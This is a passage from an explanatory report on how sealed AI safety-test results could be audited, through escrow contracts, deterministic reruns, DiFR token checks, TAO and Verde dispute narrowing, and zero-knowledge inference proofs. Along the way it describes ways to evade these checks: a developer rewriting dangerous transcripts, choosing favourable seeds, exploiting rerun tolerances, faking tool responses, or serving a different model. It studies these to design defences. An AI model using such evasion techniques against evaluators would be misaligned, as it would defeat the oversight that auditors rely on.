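Transaction fees reduce the margin. With γ at 0.45, fees of a tenth of x would reduce it to zero. Schwartzbach shows that the parties can get any margin by also giving the winner the loser's wager, but this requires larger wagers. To restore a margin of 0.4x with γ at 0.45, each side would have to wager 8.5x, and nothing would be left to pay the arbiter.

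The γ in these formulas is what the parties believe about the arbiter. If they disagree, the contract has to use the more pessimistic figure, so the guarantee fails as soon as either side thinks the arbiter is no better than chance. That could easily happen with developers and their critics, and few arbiters have a measured error rate. Schwartzbach considers Kleros, an online jury that rewards jurors for voting with the majority, and notes that nobody had studied how often it is wrong. (What is known about real arbiters comes later.)

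*Accord* (2026), which describes another such jury system, warns that an attacker can also control a ruling by acquiring most of the jurors' stake or by bribing them. Users should therefore bring only disputes worth less than the cheaper attack. In its example, a dispute over a freelancer's fee of about $2,000, each juror who votes with the final ruling earns about $7 plus a share of the penalties that other jurors pay. The release of a large AI model involves far more money, so anonymous jurors paid at these rates would be a poor choice.

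Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, later checked whether threats can undermine the design. On a blockchain, a party can publish a program that binds it to carry out a threat, and the other side can read it and respond. They compared Schwartzbach's escrow with one for digital goods, where both sides leave deposits and the contract settles disputes by comparing hashes. In the hash-based escrow, a seller can threaten to withhold the goods unless the buyer binds itself to dispute the delivery. The buyer then receives the right file, has to dispute it anyway, and loses the deposit when the hashes match. The seller earns nothing extra, so the attack is useful only for hurting the buyer. It fails against Schwartzbach's design, partly because the arbiter might wrongly side with the buyer.

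### A wager on the invented result

In the invented example, Schwartzbach's design would have the developer leave a deposit x when it announces its 1.9% rate. The second evaluator can later wager λ that the true rate was at or above the 3% limit. The developer then either gives up the deposit or matches the wager, in which case an arbiter reads the transcripts. The limits on λ are the same as before.

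However, γ is the chance of a wrong verdict on the whole test, which can be much higher than the chance of a mistake on one answer. Suppose the developer graded correctly, and the arbiter regrades all 2,000 answers and gets 98% of them right. The arbiter would wrongly mark about 39 of the 1,962 harmless answers as useful help and miss about one of the 38 useful ones. The count would rise to about 76, well over the limit of 60, so the honest developer would nearly always lose. Even an error rate of 1.1% on the harmless answers would bring the count to the limit roughly half the time.

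It would be better for the second evaluator to name the answers it contests, and for several experts to grade only those, than for the arbiter to regrade everything. The experts would use grading rules that the developer sealed before the test. But the second evaluator has to see the answers before it can contest any, so somebody has to read all the transcripts before the main dispute can begin.

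It also isn't always obvious which disputes need an arbiter. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a system that compensates people for damage by AI agents, such as deleting too much of a database. If signed records are enough to calculate the payment from terms the parties fixed in advance, the claim goes through unless somebody challenges it within a set period. If the records are incomplete or the terms call for judgement, the claim goes to arbitration. Two people independently sorted ten test cases using the text of the contract and agreed on eight.

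The system excludes leaks of secret data because nobody can undo a leak or cap the harm in advance. The same applies to dangerous transcripts. Although a deposit can cover a developer's costs from a pointless dispute, it can't compensate anyone if the arbiter's copy leaks.

### Treating refusal as a loss

Under Schwartzbach's contract, a seller who doesn't answer a dispute in time loses it, as if the goods had never arrived. The same rule applies in a version that replaces the arbiter with a coin toss. The seller commits to a random bit, the buyer names another, and the seller opens the commitment so that the two bits together determine the winner. A seller who sees that they have lost the toss gains nothing by refusing to open the commitment, because refusing also loses the dispute.

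This rule could apply to sealed results, with the developer forfeiting its deposit if it doesn't open the commitment by a deadline. To discourage delay, Schwartzbach suggests another deposit that shrinks after a grace period. If the grace period were 10 days and the deadline 30, a developer that answered on day 15 would lose a quarter of this deposit.

The rule works only if the forfeit for refusing to open the transcripts is at least as large as the penalty under the worst ruling. Otherwise a developer with very damaging transcripts will pay the forfeit and keep them sealed. A developer may also have a good reason to refuse, such as the risk of a leak. The contract should therefore require the developer to open the transcripts to the arbiter alone, which leaves less excuse for refusing.

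### Who would start a dispute over results nobody can see

All of this depends on somebody complaining. The buyer in an escrow knows whether the parcel arrived, but the second evaluator in the invented example has only its own result of 6% to go on. Without that test, there would have been little reason to suspect anything.

Optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results there, have a known weakness. A result stands unless somebody disputes it, so in principle one honest checker is enough to keep the system safe. But *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) points out that letting anyone check doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. Checking costs money, and it finds nothing when everyone behaves well. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Landis (2023) models it in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* and finds that a checker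 with little or no stake of its own would rather guess and risk the penalty than pay to find out the truth.

Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated inflated claims with no challenger present to check them. In their database test, uncompensated losses rose about fivefold, from 3,782 units to 18,853. The units are artificial and this was a worst case, but no other attack they tried did nearly as much damage.

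They also give a formula for when a challenge is worthwhile. If both sides stake the same amount and checking costs little, a challenger needs a better than even chance of winning. In the invented example, the second evaluator wins if the developer cheated and gives up, or if the developer was honest and the arbiter errs. With γ at 0.3, the evaluator has an even chance of winning when it puts the probability of cheating at 2 in 7. An evaluator with a result of 6% might well be that suspicious, but an outsider who has seen only a hash and a score of 1.9% probably wouldn't be.

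If the challenger's wager were half the deposit instead of all of it, a suspicion of 1 in 21 would be enough to justify a challenge. But a groundless challenge would then cost only a twentieth of the deposit on average, which a competitor might be willing to pay to cause trouble.

### How large the penalty must be

A rough model shows what rare disputes do to deterrence. Suppose a developer gains G by publishing a false result, for example by releasing its model months earlier. Somebody starts a dispute with probability p. The arbiter then rules correctly with probability 1 − γ, and the developer pays a penalty F. The expected penalty is p(1 − γ)F, so cheating doesn't pay if

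F > G/(p(1 − γ)).

If p is 0.05 and γ is 0.3, F has to be about 29 times G. For a gain of $10 million, that would be about $286 million. The frequency of disputes matters much more than the quality of the arbiter:

| Chance of a dispute p | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22G | 29G | 36G |
| 0.2 | 5.6G | 7.1G | 9.1G |
| 0.5 | 2.2G | 2.9G | 3.6G |

A penalty of 29G would be hard on honest developers. If they faced disputes as often as dishonest ones, they would lose an average of pγF through the arbiter's mistakes, which is 0.43G when γ is 0.3 and F is at its minimum. Honest developers should attract fewer disputes, but perhaps not many fewer when nobody can see the results.

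The developer would also have to deposit the money in advance, since a smart contract can only take what somebody has paid into it. If capital costs 5% a year, locking up 29G costs more than 1.4G a year, so an honest developer would spend more on its deposit each year than a dishonest one could gain by cheating. A court can impose a large fine without a deposit, which is a good reason to rely on law for the penalty and use the contract for smaller matters such as fees and deadlines.

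### Whether silence counts as bad news

Economists have argued that no penalty may be needed, because people will assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. Grossman (1981) illustrates this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller said, so the seller does best by telling them everything. Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about salespeople who choose which facts to show a buyer in *Good News and Bad News*, published the same year.

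Several of the assumptions Grossman states don't hold for the invented developer. If they did, the argument would suggest that a developer with good transcripts would open them without waiting for a dispute, and that everyone should distrust one that didn't.

In the model, developers lose nothing by disclosing, but in the example disclosure is dangerous because even an honest developer has 38 transcripts that nobody should publish. Good and bad developers both keep quiet, so outsiders can infer very little from their silence. This objection is much weaker if the developer can open the results privately to an arbiter, and a developer that refused even that would deserve some suspicion.

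The model also assumes that anyone can check the seller's statement afterwards at no cost. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a claim that a product will make the buyer happy, which isn't. The hash of a transcript is also easy to check. It is harder to check whether an answer gave useful help, though good grading rules would make this easier.

Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists options for how much outside evaluators working at a developer could publish about their review. Under the most secretive option, the public never learns that the review happened, so it can't judge the review or press the developer to fix what the evaluators found. A public commitment helps somewhat, because it shows that the developer has sealed results it could open, and the public can then see if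 the developer later refuses.

Finally, somebody has to notice that something was not disclosed. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures how often leading AI developers make undisclosed changes to their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Outsiders can detect these changes by comparing the old text with the new, but they can't compare two sets of transcripts they have never seen.

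Grossman also argues that when quality is too hard to describe or check, a seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. The invented developer could promise to pay if an independent evaluator, using an agreed setup and grading rules, found a rate of 3% or more. Nobody would have to open the original transcripts to decide whether the developer owed money, although people could still argue about how to grade the evaluator's new ones.

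### Inspecting only on default

Another economic argument seems to support opening results only when something goes wrong. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers people who know their own income when others must pay to check it. For a loan, the cheapest arrangement is often a fixed repayment, with an inspection only if the borrower fails to pay. A borrower who can pay has no reason to claim otherwise, since the inspection would expose the lie, and the lender has nothing left to check once it has been paid in full.

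In Townsend's model, a bad report is the one that needs checking, and it automatically triggers an inspection, which the borrower can avoid only by handing over money. A developer, however, can announce 1.9% without giving anything up, whatever the true rate is. With sealed results, a good report therefore needs checking, but nothing about it triggers an inspection.

Townsend also found that random inspection can be cheaper than inspecting after every default, and it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes something similar for rollups, with random tests of individual checkers to make sure they stay attentive when there is no fraud to find. If an auditor opened one sealed result in four at random and took each to the arbiter, the penalty needed with γ at 0.3 would fall from about 29G to 5.7G, even if nobody complained. The developer would then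 have to let someone read its transcripts even when there was no dispute.

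## Experiments in rerunning a disputed model computation

An auditor who reruns the invented test to look for rewritten answers has to work with a very large model file, and two runs of the model often give different answers even when no one has tampered with either. Researchers have worked on both problems, mostly for customers who rent computing power from companies they don't trust.

### Sealing a large model is cheap

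*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports hashing an 8-billion-parameter model in about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. The hash included the two extra numbers that training keeps for each weight, so at four bytes per number the total was about 96 gigabytes. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would take about 2.6 minutes if the disk can supply the data fast enough. The invented developer's 2,000 transcripts might come to 20 megabytes, which would take a few milliseconds.

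Moving the model and running it is harder. Sending a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes more than two hours, and holding it in memory takes at least 13 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) with 80 gigabytes each. Somebody also has to keep a copy safe until a dispute arises, which may take years.

The computing needed to rerun a question-and-answer test is inexpensive. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the 2,000 invented answers average 500 tokens each, they total a million tokens, and rerunning the whole test would cost a few dollars. Rerunning the model's training to check how the developer made it could cost tens of millions of dollars.

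Checking can take even less computation when the auditor already has the answers, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in parallel. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking takes about 1% of the original computation. But their formula counts the checker's work on the prompt and omits its work on the answer, so the three- to fivefold speed-up that Karvonen and colleagues cite seems a safer guide.

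### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The person deciding a dispute may not be able to afford a full rerun. Computer scientists have a method for this called refereed delegation. If two parties run the same program from the same starting point and get different results, there must be a first step at which they diverged. Each party hashes its intermediate state after every step. If the program has 1,024 steps, they first compare their hashes for step 512. If the hashes match, the parties diverged later, and otherwise they diverged at that step or earlier. Ten comparisons narrow the disagreement to a single step, and the referee reruns only that step.

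Arun and colleagues built Verde, a system that adapts this to AI models in two phases. They describe it for training, but it also works for running a finished model.

The first phase finds the training step at which the parties diverged. Hashing the whole model after each of many thousands of steps would take too long, so each party saves only some of its intermediate states, or checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint that differs, and the parties rerun the steps between it and the previous checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until they reach a single step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a party reruns less than 6% of the training and stores a few hundred gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. With 100 checkpoints, it reruns about 1% but stores a few terabytes.

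The second phase looks inside that step. A training step is a long chain of operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operator, both parties record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The root of a Merkle tree over these records is the hash that each party already gave in the first phase, so neither can switch to a different set of records now. The referee then finds the first record on which they differ:

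- If the records describe different operators, the referee checks them against the agreed design of the model.
- If they list different inputs, the referee asks for proof of where the inputs came from, which only the honest party can give.
- If the inputs match and the outputs don't, the referee calculates the output.

Only the last case requires significant computing, and even then the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources that running the model takes.

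Verde guarantees that if at least one party is honest, the referee accepts that party's result. If both are dishonest, the referee will catch one of them and accept the other's wrong result. The guarantee also assumes that two honest parties get the same numbers down to the last bit, but they often don't with ordinary software.

### Why two honest runs differ

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab reports giving a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0, so the model should always have picked the most likely one. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8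 as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and the software splits these sums among the parts of a GPU.

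How the software splits up its calculations depends on how many requests the server is handling together (the batch size), so a busy server rounds differently from a quiet one. Readers usually wouldn't notice any change. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that token.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often this happens. They gave two models the same 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, again at temperature 0:

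| Model | Wording changed | Final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7% to 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.6% to 94.9% |

If the invented test behaved like this, the auditor would find different wording in between 700 and 1,200 of the 2,000 transcripts even if nobody had altered them. The auditor couldn't distinguish these from the 22 answers rewritten to lower a true count of 60 to 38. Comparing only the grades wouldn't reveal the 22 either, since between 24 and 50 grades would change without any tampering.

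The total is much steadier, because the changes in the two directions mostly cancel out. Accuracy moved by at most 0.3 percentage points, which would be 6 answers out of 2,000. So if a rerun at temperature 0 gave 60 useful answers instead of 38, the auditor would have good reason to be suspicious, but could not tell which transcripts were false. However, answers about dangerous biology may vary more than answers to school maths problems.

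### What an exact rerun costs

One remedy is to make the software add numbers in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that does this and gives identical results on different types of GPU. On one type of GPU, RepOps made an 8-billion-parameter model take 98% longer to run and 126% longer to fine-tune (train further on a small amount of data). RepOps also works only on a single GPU and with 32-bit numbers, while developers usually spread large models over many GPUs and use shorter numbers to save memory.

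Thinking Machines Lab had the more modest aim of stopping batch size from changing a model's output on fixed hardware. With its new software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The slowdown has shrunk since then. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. Xin and colleagues noticed that much of the fast software already adds in a consistent order, and that results vary because servers switch between routines as the batch changes. They fixed only the few values that control the switching and got exact repeats at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal response time per token. In the same tests, the built-in exact modes of two popular server programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The Chinese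 developer DeepSeek also uses exact software for training and running its models, with "minimal performance overhead" according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

These figures matter a great deal to a company that serves millions of customers. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example in which a single request for an exact answer slows down every other request in its batch, cutting the server's output by 56%. They matter much less for a safety test, because even a tenfold slowdown would raise the cost of the invented test only from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to run such a test in an exact mode.

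The developer may not even need special software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary server programs repeat their results exactly if the auditor uses:

- the same model of GPU (a different card of the same model will do)
- the same software versions
- the same number format for the weights
- the same division of the work among GPUs
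- the same batch size

Only the batch size changes during a test, and recording it adds one whole number to the log for each pass through the model. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference, except with some software for compressed models, in which parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The log may need a little more than Cankaya suggests, because Xin and colleagues point out that the sums also depend on how much of a prompt the server has kept from earlier requests.

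With such a log, a developer could no longer blame rounding for a transcript that doesn't match. But the developer has to keep the log during the test, because nobody can reconstruct the batch sizes afterwards.

If a dispute arises years later, the original GPUs may also be gone. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several types of GPU on an ordinary processor and matches their results bit for bit. It has reproduced a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the models likely to be in dispute. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead avoids rounding differences by calculating in whole numbers. Different machines then produce identical results, so any third party can act as referee. However, the developer would have to run its model this way from the start.

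### Accepting small differences

TAO, a system that Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) presented at the EuroSys conference, lets honest parties differ slightly. It works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes two Merkle roots, one for the weights and one for the graph, which lists the model's operators and how they connect. The owner also commits to the largest difference allowed at each operator.
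2. Whoever runs the model publishes a hash that covers both roots, the input, the output, and the hardware and software. The result becomes final unless somebody objects within the challenge window.
3. A challenger who has rerun the model and got a result too far from the published one can open a dispute. The party that ran the model splits the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the limits. They repeat this until one operator is left.
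4. A check against a mathematical bound, or a vote by a small committee that reruns the operator, decides who was right.

The mathematical bound comes from the theory of rounding. When a computer adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from rounding once. For 32-bit numbers u is 2⁻²⁴, so with 4,096 numbers the bound is about 0.00024. Real rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are independent, the error stays below roughly 4u√n more than 99.9% of the time, which here is 0.000015, or 16 times smaller.

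The theoretical bounds are still loose, so Yao and colleagues also ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU. They set empirical thresholds at three times the largest differences recorded at each operator. For language models, the measured differences were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. The committee votes using the empirical thresholds, so TAO needs an honest majority on the committee whenever the theoretical bounds are too loose to settle a dispute.

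The experiments tested TAO on an image classifier (ResNet-152), two language models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion). On Qwen3-8B, the settings that TAO requires added 0.3% to the response time. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds when each round split the computation in two, and the challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of a single pass through the model. Recording a dispute on Ethereum would cost about $180 to $195 at the prices used earlier for the bet between Alice and Bob.

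Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, so the team also attacked their own system. They slightly altered the numbers inside the model, trying to change its output while staying within the limits. Under the empirical thresholds, the attack never succeeded on any of the three models they tried it on, even with thresholds three times looser, and 1,000 honest runs raised no false alarms. Under the theoretical bounds, it succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on Qwen3-8B, and up to 12.6% with the looser version that ignores cancellation.

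The 0% result is less reassuring than it sounds. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and at temperature 0 it picks the highest. The researchers chose the attack's target tokens at random, and most scored far below the top token. Even for the closest fifth of targets, the average gap on Qwen3-8B was about 18 points, judging by the reported results, and the attack closed only about 0.77 points of it.

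In ordinary text, the second most likely token is often much less than 18 points behind the first. A gap of 0.77 means the model rates the second token a little less than half as likely as the first. If the attack works equally well on small gaps, a dishonest developer could choose between the top two tokens at many places in a transcript. Where "Sure" and "Sorry" are nearly tied as the first word, that choice could decide whether the answer is dangerous. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a rule for near-ties in advance, which would help provided the rule covers every gap the thresholds allow a cheat to close.

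### Checking the text itself

DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, doesn't need a record of the model's internal numbers. It relies on the fact that a model's random choices can be reproduced. Above temperature 0, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. It generates these numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so anyone with the same seed gets the same numbers.

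For each position in a transcript, the auditor runs the model on the preceding text and calculates

zᵢ = sᵢ + T·gᵢ

for every token i, where s is the model's score, T is the temperature and g is the random number. If the token with the highest z is the one in the transcript, the difference is zero. Otherwise the auditor records how far the transcript's token falls short of the highest, up to a fixed maximum, and averages these differences over many tokens. Honest runs usually choose the same token, with more than 98% matching, and most of the remaining differences are small.

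The DiFR experiments tested whether 4-bit quantization could be detected in three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for each setup. This kind of quantization stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behaviour. Within 300 output tokens, DiFR distinguished quantized models from unquantized ones with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

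Subtler changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when only the model's working memory was compressed to 8 bits. When the researchers allowed for several types of GPU, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 on the largest model. They haven't tested DiFR with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check.

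A second version compares short fingerprints of the model's internal state and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. However, it cannot detect rewritten transcripts, because a developer could write any text, run it through the real model, and save valid fingerprints.

Token comparison suits the invented dispute better, but the auditor would have to score each transcript separately and look for unusually large differences, because an average over the whole test would hide the 22 rewritten answers. If the developer replaced a long, helpful answer with a stock refusal, most of the evidence will be in the first word or two, because the rest of the refusal is almost entirely predictable from them.

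The developer also must not choose the seeds. Suppose the model helps with a certain question half the time. A developer that can pick its own seed needs two tries on average to get a refusal, and the transcript will then pass every check, because the model did produce it. The auditor could supply the seeds, or the developer could derive them from a public random number drawn after it sealed the questions.

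### When only the developer has the model

All three methods assume that somebody other than the accused party can run the model:

| Method | What the challenger needs | What the referee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verde | the whole program, with enough computing power to run it | the model's design, its starting weights and the data, with little computing power |
| TAO | the weights, the input and comparable hardware | the inputs to one operator |
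| DiFR | the weights, the prompts, the seeds and the method of choosing tokens | no separate referee |

Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders can't use DiFR on a company that keeps its weights private. Yao and colleagues limit TAO to public models and to settings where authorised checkers can rerun the computation. The second evaluator in the invented example has none of what a challenger needs. Verde's guarantee doesn't apply there either, because it requires one honest party to have run the same program, and only the developer can run it.

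An auditor or an escrow organisation would therefore need access to the weights, perhaps on the developer's premises or inside a secure enclave. A trusted auditor with that access could rerun all of a test like the invented one for a few dollars, so narrowing the dispute would add little. Narrowing is more useful in disputes about training, where a full rerun is impractical. It could also limit what a court-appointed referee sees. If the developer and an escrow organisation both ran the model and disagreed, the referee in a scheme like TAO's would need only the inputs to one operator in the computation, which might be some megabytes, instead of a terabyte of weights.

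Access also isn't enough if the developer sealed too little. To repeat the test exactly, the auditor needs the weights, a complete copy of the software, the type and number of GPUs, the log of batch sizes, the seeds and the full prompts, including any hidden instructions the developer added. If a separate filter blocked or rewrote some answers, the auditor needs the filter too. Everything except the weights is small by comparison and would take no noticeable time to hash.

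A successful rerun is evidence that the sealed weights produced the transcripts, but customers may be using a different version of the model. In the invented example, this could explain why the second evaluator got 6%. An auditor with the sealed weights could check by sending prompts to the public service and scoring the replies with DiFR, but the service would have to let the auditor set the seeds. Testing only at temperature 0 would make seeds unnecessary, but a dishonest company could then run the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one the rest of the time.

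Some developers use another AI model to grade the answers. An auditor can rerun that grader too and confirm that it marked 38 answers as useful help. If the second evaluator objects that the grader is too lenient, reproducing its grades won't resolve the dispute.

### Agents, tools and live websites

Many newer tests give the model a task instead of a question. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading files and visiting websites, and it decides what to do next based on the results. Rerunning such a test from the beginning rarely reproduces the original run. Websites and search results may have changed, and programs may depend on the time of day. Even if nothing outside has changed, a small rounding difference may lead the agent to type a different command, after which the two runs have little in common.

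The auditor can avoid much of this if the developer recorded every command and every response. The model's next token depends only on the text before it, which for an agent includes everything the tools returned. Instead of letting the agent run freely, the auditor can feed the recording to the model and check at each point whether it would have written the recorded next token, without querying any website again. DiFR already works this way for ordinary text, and Yao and colleagues describe how TAO could first find the earliest wrong step in a long run and then the wrong operator within that step.

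Rerunning the model checks only its outputs in the recording, not the responses it received. Suppose an agent tried to break into a test server and failed. The auditor can confirm that the sealed model would have typed those commands in reply to those error messages. But a developer that wanted a low score could have invented the error messages or made the server impossible to break into, and the model's outputs would still pass the check.

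For a closed test environment, the developer can seal a complete copy of the virtual machine, including its files, programs and clock settings. An auditor can then start the copy, type the recorded commands and check whether the responses are the same. Some differences, such as process numbers and timings, will be harmless, so the parties should agree beforehand on which ones to ignore.

Nobody can seal a copy of a live website in this way. The best available substitute is a recording of the traffic between the agent and the internet, preferably made by someone other than the developer and hashed as it arrives. An auditor could trust the recording about as much as they trust the person who made it. The second evaluator couldn't use it to test whether a better prompt would have led the agent to succeed, because it would contain only the pages the agent visited and no responses to commands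 it never gave.

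## Experiments in proving a result without opening the model

Rerunning a disputed test requires someone other than the developer to run the model. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that requirement. The developer would publish the score, a hash of the model's weights, and a proof that the model with that hash produced the score. Anyone could then check the proof without seeing the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to demonstrate this from start to finish for many kinds of model. Their method has four steps:

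1. The developer converts the model into a fixed list of arithmetic operations, called a circuit. Software derives two keys from it, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the usual way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each question, the developer makes a proof that the model with the published hash gives that output for that input.
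4. The developer bundles the proofs and publishes them with the score.

Someone who later doubts one of the model's answers can challenge the developer to prove that the same model produced it. The developer fails the challenge if it can't make a proof with the same hash. Making proofs takes the most computation, but it can wait because a proof needs only the weights and the saved inputs and outputs. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". It suits sealed disclosure well, since the invented developer could seal its 2,000 transcripts now and prove only the ones that somebody disputes.

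A plain bundle of proofs reveals every output, so the invented developer couldn't publish one without exposing its 38 dangerous answers. South and colleagues also describe a further proof that calculates the score and reveals nothing else. Their design treats the questions as public, so the developer would also have to adapt it to keep them secret, for example by proving its result for the questions committed to by a published Merkle root.

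The experiments used small models, including a classifier of handwritten digits, part of a program that generates faces, and nanoGPT, a small imitation of the 2019 language model GPT-2. Proving results for language models took a lot of computation because each new token needed its own proof.

### How a proof of inference works

A proof has to convince someone that billions of multiplications are correct without that person repeating them. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this for multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the developer says that multiplying table A by table B gives table C. The checker picks a random column of numbers r and compares Cr with A(Br). If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications,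 while the check takes about 50 million.

The checker still needs all three tables for this, and table A contains the secret weights. Newer proof systems avoid this problem with a method called sumcheck. The checker sends random numbers, and the developer's replies reduce the claim about whole tables to a claim about one weighted sum of the entries in each. The developer then proves that the sum for A agrees with its commitment to the weights.

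*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of this kind in detail. The developer commits to the weights and to the intermediate numbers from the run. For steps that aren't simple multiplications and additions, Sable uses a table of permitted input-output pairs and proves that every pair from the run appears in it. A text of 16,384 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model involves about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion lookups, which is why producing a proof takes so much more computation than running the model.

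To keep the arithmetic fast, Sable works with remainders after division by a prime number p, here about 2.1 billion. A developer could cheat by substituting one number for another with the same remainder, such as p + 5 for 5. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of the numbers at every step.

The developer can make the proof without a checker present. Software derives the "random" numbers from a hash of the developer's commitments, so the developer can't pick them. The developer could still change something and try again, but a false proof in Sable has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of passing on each attempt, which is too small for retrying to work.

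Finally, a zero-knowledge system mixes in random values so that the checker can learn nothing about the weights from the numbers it sees. Sable omits this step, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. Proving each of the 2,000 invented transcripts separately would produce about a tenth of that number of proofs.

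### What full proofs cost

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, say that a full proof usually takes at least a thousand times as much computation as the original task. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, say that zkLLM covered only parts of the process. Their system proves every token of an answer, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. Spreading the work over many machines raised the best rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

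Sable is much faster than zkLLM, taking between 0.48 and 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, compared with about 30 for zkLLM. On one GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds, and four such texts together in 253 seconds. A single text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. Proving with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

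Anthropic released the FlashProve system in the same month, November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to check which model answered them. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters that uses only about 17 billion of them per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes 39 minutes. Each proof is 18.8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

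| System | Model | Proving speed on one machine | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | up to 13 billion parameters | up to 15 minutes per inference | yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 tokens a second | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 65 tokens a second | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens a second | yes |

The systems use different machines and prove different claims. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, including the question. Its rate of 110 tokens a second counts all the text in 24 such windows, which together take just under four minutes, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Solberg points out that, by default, each window's proof checks only the one token that the model rates most likely to come next. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way to verify a model's output, cites a time of 58.8 seconds for one such proof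 made on its own, for comparison.

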